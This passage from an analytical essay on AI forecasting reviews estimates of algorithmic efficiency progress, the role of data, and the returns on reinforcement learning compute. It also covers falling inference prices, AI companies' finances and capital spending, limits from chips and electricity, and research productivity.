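The regression does seem to underestimate the effect of data. It estimates β at about 0.04, whereas experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Because the estimate of progress divides by β, Whitfill's first-pass correction makes progress nine times slower. That would lengthen the headline halving time from 8 months to six years. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, so six years isn't a serious estimate, but the calculation shows how much the halving time depends on one assumption.

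The data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. It also can't show a slowdown within that period, because q grows at a constant rate in the equation.

### Estimates from capability scores

Capability scores make it possible to include newer models and some of the gains from post-training. Ho and colleagues related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

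C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, then calculated b for every model. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

The estimate is very sensitive to k, because k is a divisor inside an exponent. Using only the Llama 2 family gives 4× a year, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. The same fit implies that, with compute held constant, better algorithms and data would add about 0.3 capability units a year at the frontier, roughly half of the 0.55 units by which the best models improved. The 0.3 estimate has a range of 0.1 to 0.5 and depends on new methods helping equally at every scale.

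Aaron Scher used a more direct method for catch-up progress. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, took a series of score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them, then fitted a line to their compute over time. Some of the results were:

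| Score threshold | Record-setting models | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |

A weighted average across thresholds gives the 60× in the title, and the median is 16×. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

One critic argued in the comments that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher excluded them, the average was 44× and the median didn't change, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic's other objections are stronger. A method whose estimates range from 2× to 30,000× can't be very reliable. Newer models are also more likely to have trained for the benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they answer.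 Even so, the critic agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress. For the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall and the critic about a 13-fold fall.

The first model to reach a threshold can be a poor starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3, scored in the same range and, by Scher's figures, used far less compute, but it is implausible that algorithms improved tenfold that week. The choice of threshold also matters. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%.

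Ho's best guess, after reviewing all these estimates, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This figure includes gains from better data and post-training as well as from better algorithms.

### Retraining models without particular innovations

Ablation experiments avoid the problem of comparing different laboratories. Researchers remove one component from a model, retrain it and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for small Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. They also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that led the field before the Transformer was introduced in 2017.

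Most individual changes saved less than half of the compute. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, gave a gain of 7.9×, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for other innovations raised the total to about 76×. The 2024 regression implies a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, so nearly all of that gain seemed unexplained.

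Gundlach and colleagues found much of the efficiency gain by varying the scale of training. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase in its compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the 2023 level on the trend for notable models, gives a gain of about 352× from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. The very largest models of that year used far more compute.

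Correcting how laboratories divide compute between model size and data also yields larger gains at larger scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. This correction adds another 3.7× at the same 2023 budget. Smaller innovations bring the total gain to 3,360×, and the two larger changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

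Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising after researchers stop inventing anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary field that switches to Transformers in 2018 and changes nothing else until 2025. If larger training runs make the Transformer's advantage ten times greater over those years, the usual method counts this as a tenfold algorithmic improvement.

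The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage. That advantage may not actually be constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which it grows with compute, reaching 7× in one and 20× in the other.

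The main weakness is the extrapolation across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute, from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer scaling exponents by 25% can move the total from 3,360× to as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×. The experiments give good evidence that some innovations help more at larger scale, but only a rough idea of how much.

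### How much comes from better data?

Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain gains of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. He thinks much of the difference comes from better data, crediting the argument to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Laboratories have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, answers written by paid experts, and AI-generated synthetic data.

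Patel and Han tested this by choosing one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then training models on different combinations of the two. They compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both together reduced it 1.57-fold a year.

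This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who trained every model on the same dataset and measured loss on it, so their experiments couldn't detect improvements in data. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, too few to capture the growing benefits of some designs. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Their 3:1 split between data and recipes may therefore be wrong for frontier models. They add that better recipes may have contributed mainly by preventing very large training runs from failing, which small-scale measurements of efficiency would miss.

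Ho says capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew. Innovations whose benefits depend on larger training runs can't explain that, so his observation favours data over scale.

### What speedruns measure

In a speedrun, people compete to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Because the target and the hardware stay the same, records show progress without estimates of a company's compute. But some of that progress is very specific. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions that a speedrun based on nanoGPT, a small open-source model, got 9% faster in 2024 when someone updated the software library it ran on.

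The same essay analyses a related project, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. This 600-fold fall in seven years means the cost halved every nine months, close to the pace in the 2024 regression. But the essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 2.5 to engineering for particular chips and only 5 to better learning algorithms. On this rough breakdown, learning algorithms improved by 26% a year, close to Patel and Han's figure of 24% for model recipes.

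Speedruns measure catch-up progress at a tiny scale, so they miss most of the benefit of innovations that need large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for models trained with 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did. Speedruns also have a limit, because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. If records stopped falling, that would be weak evidence of a slowdown at the frontier, since competitors might just have run out of improvements on one small task on one machine.

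### If compute growth slows

These explanations are consistent with the same past gains but have different implications for what happens when compute grows more slowly. If new methods help equally at every scale, efficiency can keep rising at its old pace as long as researchers keep finding them. If the gains come from innovations that help more at larger scale, efficiency growth slows along with compute growth. In the earlier example of a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, halving compute growth made the wait 3.6 years if efficiency growth held and 5.1 years if it halved too. Scale-dependent innovations move the estimate towards 5.1 years, even if researchers have all the chips they need for small experiments.

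Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for the extreme case of a compute limit:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability depends on the quality of algorithms, A, and training compute, T, and equals 10,000 when both are 100. Tripling A alone changes nothing, tripling T alone triples capability, and tripling both multiplies it by nine. A regression on a period when both tripled could easily attribute half of the gain to algorithms, though better algorithms would have produced no gain without the additional compute.

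Forethought estimates that if training compute had stayed at 10^18 operations from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of about every 7 months as it actually did. Almost all of those slower gains would have come from a single change, the switch to Transformers. The table applies several of the estimates to a future in which compute stops growing and the whole 1,000-fold increase has to come from efficiency.

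| Assumption about efficiency | Growth per year | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's best guess, with gains independent of scale | 10× | 3 |
| The 2024 regression, with gains independent of scale | 2.8× | 6.6 |
| Forethought's figure for constant compute | 1.9× | 11 |
| Patel and Han's figure for public data and recipes | 1.57× | 15 |
| All gains come from scaling up existing methods | None | Never |

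A complete freeze is unlikely. Epoch AI's October 2026 chip data in *Data Insights* show that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, slower than during an earlier surge but still fast. The table mainly shows that a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow needs to know where past efficiency gains came from, and that the current evidence is consistent with almost any answer.

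Better data would make progress less dependent on training compute, though perhaps not for long. Patel and Han point out that most of the improvement they measured came from choosing better parts of the same web archive, which is finite. Synthetic data could replace it, but if the best synthetic data comes from ever-larger models, a compute slowdown would limit that source too.

Slower compute growth could also delay discoveries. A literature survey described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. This strengthens the case that compute would limit automated researchers. However, Forethought notes that larger training runs may open up methods that don't work at today's scale, so if an AI-driven acceleration began after much more scaling, there could be more left to improve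 than past progress suggests. Ho thinks such an acceleration is less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence, but he doesn't rule it out.

### Could these estimates reveal a slowdown?

None of these estimates shows that efficiency is growing more slowly. The nearest thing to a sign of a slowdown is Ho's informal guess, reported in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, that progress on pretraining loss alone had recently been somewhat below 3× a year. But in the same exchange he attributed most of the previous two years' progress to algorithms, partly because of gains in post-training. He also made the guess before OpenAI published its loss data for 2026.

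The figures do not show an acceleration either. Scher's 16× to 60× for 2023–2025 is not directly comparable to the 3× of the 2024 regression, because Scher measured catch-up progress in benchmark scores, including post-training, while the regression measured pretraining loss. Finding out whether the pace changed would require applying one method to both periods.

Even then, the error bars are too wide to detect a halving of growth. If efficiency had been growing 10× a year and its growth halved on a logarithmic scale, to 3.2×, both rates would fit inside Ho's interval of 2× to 50×. If growth halved from 2.8× to 1.7×, the new rate would fall just outside the original interval of the 2024 regression, but well inside the one based on updated data. That regression also needed more than a decade of models to produce a single average growth rate.

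Ho and colleagues tested how well their method detects changes in the pace of capability progress. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. Detecting a change in efficiency would be harder, because it also requires accurate estimates of training compute, which leading companies often keep secret.

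A laboratory could produce much better estimates by retraining the previous year's recipe at several large scales each year and comparing it with the current one. Until one publishes such results, announcements that algorithmic progress has slowed or sped up shouldn't move a forecast by much. However, the evidence on scale implies that anyone who lowers their forecast of compute growth should also lower their forecast of efficiency growth and widen the range of possible dates.

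## Returns per dollar and the growth of spending

Compute keeps growing only while someone pays for more of it. People judge whether the money is well spent by returns per dollar at the frontier, the price of an existing capability, or the financial return (the revenue companies earn on their investment). Returns per dollar at the frontier can be very poor while existing capabilities get cheaper and financial returns rise.

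### Why each step costs a multiple of the last

A model's loss usually follows a power law in training compute. Leaving out the part of the loss that no model could avoid, the relationship is:

loss = k × C^(−α)

In the power law L = kC^(−α), L is loss, C is compute, and k and α are constants. Suppose α is 0.1. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, whatever the starting point. A laboratory that has spent $1 million on compute needs $10 million to cut the loss by 21%, $100 million to cut it by 21% again, and $1 billion to do so a third time. Halving the loss takes 1,024 times as much compute.

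One extra unit of compute lowers the loss by α × loss ÷ C. After a tenfold increase in spending, the next dollar buys only about 8% as much improvement as before. As at the invented laboratory, returns per dollar fall steeply even while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, α would shrink, and a tenfold increase in spending would cut the loss by a smaller percentage than usual.

### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

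In October 2025 Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, argued that reinforcement learning turns compute into capability at a much worse rate than pretraining does. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord worked out that each covered roughly a 100-fold increase.

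Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

The comparison with pretraining is less precise because it combines estimates from different models and tasks. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Earlier estimates suggested that matching such a step with inference alone would take 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, Ord estimated that it would take a million-fold increase.

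At first, reinforcement learning still gave good returns per dollar because laboratories had used so little of it. The table shows what happens if reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09× |
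| 100% | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5× |

A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached the 100% row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind and that one more tenfold increase would end the cheap gains. Another million-fold increase from Grok 4's level would use five years of the world's electricity. Laboratories could still let models think for longer, but they would pay for that every time someone used the model. He concluded that timelines should lengthen.

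### Did 2026 bear him out?

So far, progress hasn't slowed the way Ord expected it to. METR estimated in November that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's pretraining, which Ord had counted as stalled, began to improve quickly again.

His slopes could still be right. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't plot the 2026 models on his curve. He also allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability. His slopes describe the training methods of 2024 and early 2025, and a better method could get more from the same compute. His forecast was weakest where he inferred slower overall progress from poor returns on one use of compute, since laboratories can move money to whatever works better.

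Price data partly test his claim that the gains come mainly from longer thinking. *The Price of Progress* compares how fast scores improved with and without an adjustment for the cost of running each test. Among the models that offered the best value, the adjustment cut the rate of improvement by 48% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), but by only 15% on AIME (mathematics) and 19% on SWE-bench Verified (coding). The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may have improved mathematics and coding without directly raising running costs.

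This weakens Ord's argument about cost more than his argument about thinking time. Token prices were also falling, so a model could think for longer each year on the same budget. If reasoning multiplies running costs by 30, but a given result becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, falling prices offset the increase in about two years or less.

### The price of last year's capability

That rate of 5 to 10 times a year is the paper's main finding. Its dataset combines archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Multiplying the two gives the cost of running the whole test. The team then fitted this equation:

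log(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × log-odds of the score + b₂ × time

The coefficient b₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The main estimates leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

Price falls can come from better algorithms, cheaper hardware or thinner profit margins. To reduce the effect of margins, the team looked separately at open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies compete to run these models, so none can charge much more than its costs. To account for cheaper hardware, the team then divided the yearly factor by which prices fell by 1.43, because the cost of a given level of hardware performance falls about 30% a year.

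| | Yearly fall in cost, all models | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | After removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | Too few models | |

The remaining factor of about 3 is the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress, which here includes better data and distillation. This estimate applies only to the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, less than hardware improvements alone would explain. The typical model may be a poor guide to what is technically possible, because developers also optimise for speed and for skills these tests don't cover. But the gap between the two results makes 3× a rough figure.

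Epoch AI reports a far wider range of price declines, from 9× to 900× a year depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* attributes its lower figures partly to counting the tokens a model uses, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. It also omits 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by 3× to 18× a year. These two trends are compatible. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but setting a new record takes 100 times as much inference, the record costs ten times as much. The estimated growth in cost is based on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark, so the exact rate is uncertain.

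For a forecaster, the falling price matters mostly because it shortens the time between a first demonstration and widespread use. Suppose the first AI that can do an accountant's job costs $1,000 an hour to run, while an accountant costs $50. If the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the AI becomes cheaper than the accountant after 1.3 to 1.9 years. An expensive demonstration is therefore only a weak reason to expect a long delay before AI affects the economy.

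Prices may not fall that fast if chips become scarce. Todd notes that the rental price of computing power rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling about 30% a year. He thinks the rent on one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, could climb from about $2 an hour towards $50 if AI could do the work of a remote employee.

### Is AI paying its way?

According to Constantin, Stanford's AI100 panel concluded in November 2026 that AI's economic impact doesn't yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, although investment has surpassed earlier booms. Users may be getting much more out of AI than its sellers are. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it. Companies can't use that value to pay for data centres unless they find a way to charge for it.

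Anthropic's finances have improved quickly. In December 2025 its optimistic projection for that year was an operating loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion, or about 55% of that, on compute and infrastructure, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports from the company's filing for a stock market listing. SiliconANGLE (2026) criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for reporting profitability both with and without training costs. Figures that exclude training costs are of limited use to investors, because a laboratory that stopped training new models would soon lose customers to its rivals.

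The companies that build the data centres are under more strain. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the year to September, down 70%. Free cash flow is the cash left after running the business and paying for buildings and equipment. In the latest quarter, only Microsoft's was positive. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day, even though Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled. Investors were also worried about weak growth in its search business, so AI spending doesn't explain the whole fall.

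Comparing a year's capital spending with the same year's revenue makes AI's returns look worse than they are, because the assets last for years. Google told investors that about 65% of its technical investment goes into servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of around six years, and the rest into data centres that last 7 to 40 years. If the same split holds for the roughly $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026, and the data centres last 20 years, these assets will lose about $92 billion of their value each year. AI and cloud services would have to earn at least that much on top of running costs. If new chips make the servers obsolete after three years, the figure rises to about $171 billion.

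The calculation also shows why the "not yet" in the panel's finding matters. When investment grows by more than half every year, most of the equipment is new or still on order, and revenue lags behind. An industry in that position can look unprofitable whether it will later crash or become very profitable.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending grew about 4× a year, compared with 3× at OpenAI. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

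| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending, since 2023 | 4× |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | About 4× |
| World stock of AI chips, by computing power, 2025 | About 3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Compute in frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5× |
| Capital spending by the four companies, third quarter of 2026 | 1.8× |

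Growth in chip sales has already slowed once. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly 6× in 2023, when buyers rushed to get Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The training figure is the least certain for recent models. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest run it could identify was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A laboratory's total compute can also grow without larger training runs, because serving customers uses a lot of it.

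Growth in dollars is only a rough guide to growth in compute. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity use because newer chips do more with each watt. Soaring memory prices, however, reduce the compute each dollar buys. Of the $190 billion Microsoft planned to spend in 2026, $25 billion was for higher component prices, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI capex is booming*. Counting operations can also mislead. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year in which raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×.

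Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely, and The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that Wall Street forecasts could exceed that figure.

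Spending $1 trillion in 2027 would set a record, but growth would still have slowed. The total would be only 37% above these companies' 2026 plans, and their spending has been growing about 70% a year. Continuing at that rate would take more than $1.2 trillion. Comparing 2027 spending with the earlier trend is therefore a better way to detect a change in the growth of compute than comparing it with 2026 spending.

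### How long can the money last?

Anthropic can pay for fourfold growth in compute as long as its revenue grows about as fast. The table starts from the 55% of revenue that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 and assumes that compute spending keeps quadrupling.

| Yearly growth in revenue | Compute as a share of revenue after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 22% | 9% |
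| 4× | 55% | 55% |
| 3× | 73% | 98% |
| 2× | 110% | 220% |

Recent growth is easily at the top of the table. Epoch AI put Anthropic's revenue growth at about 10× a year in early 2026 and OpenAI's at 3.4×. Todd calculates that the leading laboratories' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in the first months of 2026. He notes that part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, and that Anthropic's growth may fall towards OpenAI's now that it has caught up.

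Size will eventually limit growth too. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. If it quadrupled every year, it would reach $3 trillion by May 2029, which is close to 3% of today's world output. Revenue on that scale would probably require AI to do a large share of the world's office work. So compute spending can't keep quadrupling unless AI has begun to change the economy profoundly by around 2029.

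Borrowing can cover a gap between spending and revenue for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt financing a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees most of that debt up to a limit. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while a smaller portion that has no guarantee and is repaid last pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the tenant stops paying rent.

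Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The evidence supports this for the near term, since some lenders accepted the risk without a guarantee. But the guarantors, Broadcom and Google, also sell to Anthropic, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt them and the borrower at the same time. The rating agency Moody's has warned that the spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at six companies, including Alphabet, according to The Daily Upside. Financing that worked for $50 billion may not work for $1 trillion if the guarantors have no spare cash.

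Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a projection from June that the five biggest cloud companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to fund further spending growth from rising profits, savings or debt. Investors have complained, but the companies haven't changed their plans much. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

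### Chips, power and lead times

For now, supply limits compute more than demand does. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows 3× to 4× a year, while demand grows about 10×. Epoch AI found that the bottleneck in 2025 was memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Manufacturers can expand both, but new factories take years to build.

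Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Together they used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and kept quadrupling their compute every year while the world total grew 2.5×, they would need all of it by the spring of 2029. In practice their growth would have to slow sooner, because Google, Meta and others need chips too.

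After that, the laboratories' compute could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or over 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

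Projecting electricity capacity gives a similar date. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If that tripled every year, it would reach 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and 154 by the end of 2029. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the expansion in 2029 alone would cost $3.9 trillion. Local politics may slow construction before then. Constantin notes that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

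Even a sharp financial shock wouldn't stop the world's stock of compute from growing, because the old chips would keep running. Suppose chip sales, measured in computing power, have been growing 2.5× a year, chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, and nobody retires any. The table shows how fast the stock would grow if yearly spending levelled off, or if it halved and then levelled off.

| Year after the shock | Growth in compute if spending is flat | If spending halves |
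|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 39% |
| 2 | 57% | 36% |
| 3 | 47% | 35% |

Before the shock, the stock was growing 150% a year. Either path is a severe slowdown by recent standards, but the world's compute still grows by more than a third every year. Retiring worn-out chips would lower these figures, particularly in later years.

A shock would also take time to reach the laboratories, because much of the compute due in 2027 is already on order. Anthropic announced its buildout in November 2025, and lenders expect to be paying for its chips until at least the summer of 2027. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. Companies can still renegotiate or default on such commitments.

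### When poor returns would change the date

Companies' own plans suggest that spending will grow more slowly from about 2028. SiliconANGLE cites an OpenAI projection of $121 billion of compute spending by 2028. If that figure is for 2028 alone, spending would grow about 1.6× a year from 2026 instead of tripling. OpenAI may have raised its plans since April, and it also expected its data centre capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. Anthropic's filing sets out plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). At fourfold annual growth, the company would spend that sum in a little over two years.

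A forecaster who already extrapolates capability trends shouldn't predict a later date for transformative AI just because the next model will cost several times as much as the last. The cost of each step was rising throughout the years that produced those trends. The AI100 panel's complaint that compute for frontier models costs too much matters only if companies come to agree with it, and in 2026 they were still buying all the chips they could get.

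Weak revenue is a better reason to move the forecast date, because it could bring the slowdown forward from around 2029 to 2027 or 2028. If compute growth fell from 4× to about 1.8× a year, the growth rate would more than halve on a logarithmic scale. In the growth models, that adds years to the wait for a distant milestone but little to the wait for a near one. Strong revenue would support an earlier date, because it would justify another doubling of capital spending and would also be evidence that AI is becoming economically transformative. If the combined revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI fell below about 3× a year and stayed there, forecasters would have perhaps a year's warning before the flow of new chips slowed.

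## Returns per researcher

Laboratories also spend money on researchers, so a forecaster can ask how much progress each one produces. Economists have measured this in older industries. In the computer chip industry, returns per researcher fell for decades while chips kept improving at a steady pace.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split long-run growth into two factors:

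growth rate of output = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by the number of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and the industry kept its pace by expanding its research effort by roughly 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues also found rising research effort and falling research productivity in every other case they studied.

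The same figures give a high value of r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the research, counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which makes r about 6. Forethought cites similar estimates, around 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though it thinks they may be somewhat too high. So ideas in chip design became much harder to find while r stayed far above 1, the threshold above which progress would accelerate if the technology did its own research.

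### What to count

Equitable Growth objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. The latest doubling added about 32 million times as many transistors to a chip as the first one did. Research productivity has fallen if output is counted in doublings, but if it is counted in transistors added, each researcher now produces nearly two million times as much as in the early 1970s.

Counting researchers is no easier. Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. An industry that spends $10 billion in a year when a researcher earns $200,000 has 50,000 effective researchers, even if half the money bought equipment. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no standard price index suits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages don't. Dividing by wages would therefore miss much of the growth in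 compute and make r look too high.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes several more difficulties, including the choice of which researchers to count. For chess programs, one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing. Since r is roughly the growth of output divided by the growth of input, a count that grows three times as fast gives an r one third as large. Bloom and his co-authors dropped their case study of the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they couldn't work out whose research to include.

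The data do little to show which count is best. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research input predicted progress significantly better than assuming that research effort had no effect. Few people believe that assumption, so this result mainly shows how little the data can establish.

### Estimates for software

Forethought collected estimates of r for several kinds of software. Most come from Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues worked.

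| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | Compute needed for training | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | Compute needed for a given playing strength | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | Training data needed | 1.6 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Efficiency | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | Efficiency | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | Efficiency on large problems | About 4 |

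The image recognition estimate is the most relevant to AI, but its range of 0.8 to 2.4 is consistent with progress either fizzling out or speeding up. The estimate also concerns the cost of training a system, while the number of automated researchers a laboratory can run depends on the cost of running each one.

The chess estimate uses Stockfish, an open-source program whose efficiency Erdil and colleagues tracked from 2013 to 2024. Efficiency rose gradually for much of that period but jumped in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks. The estimate of r can change substantially depending on how a statistical model handles such jumps.

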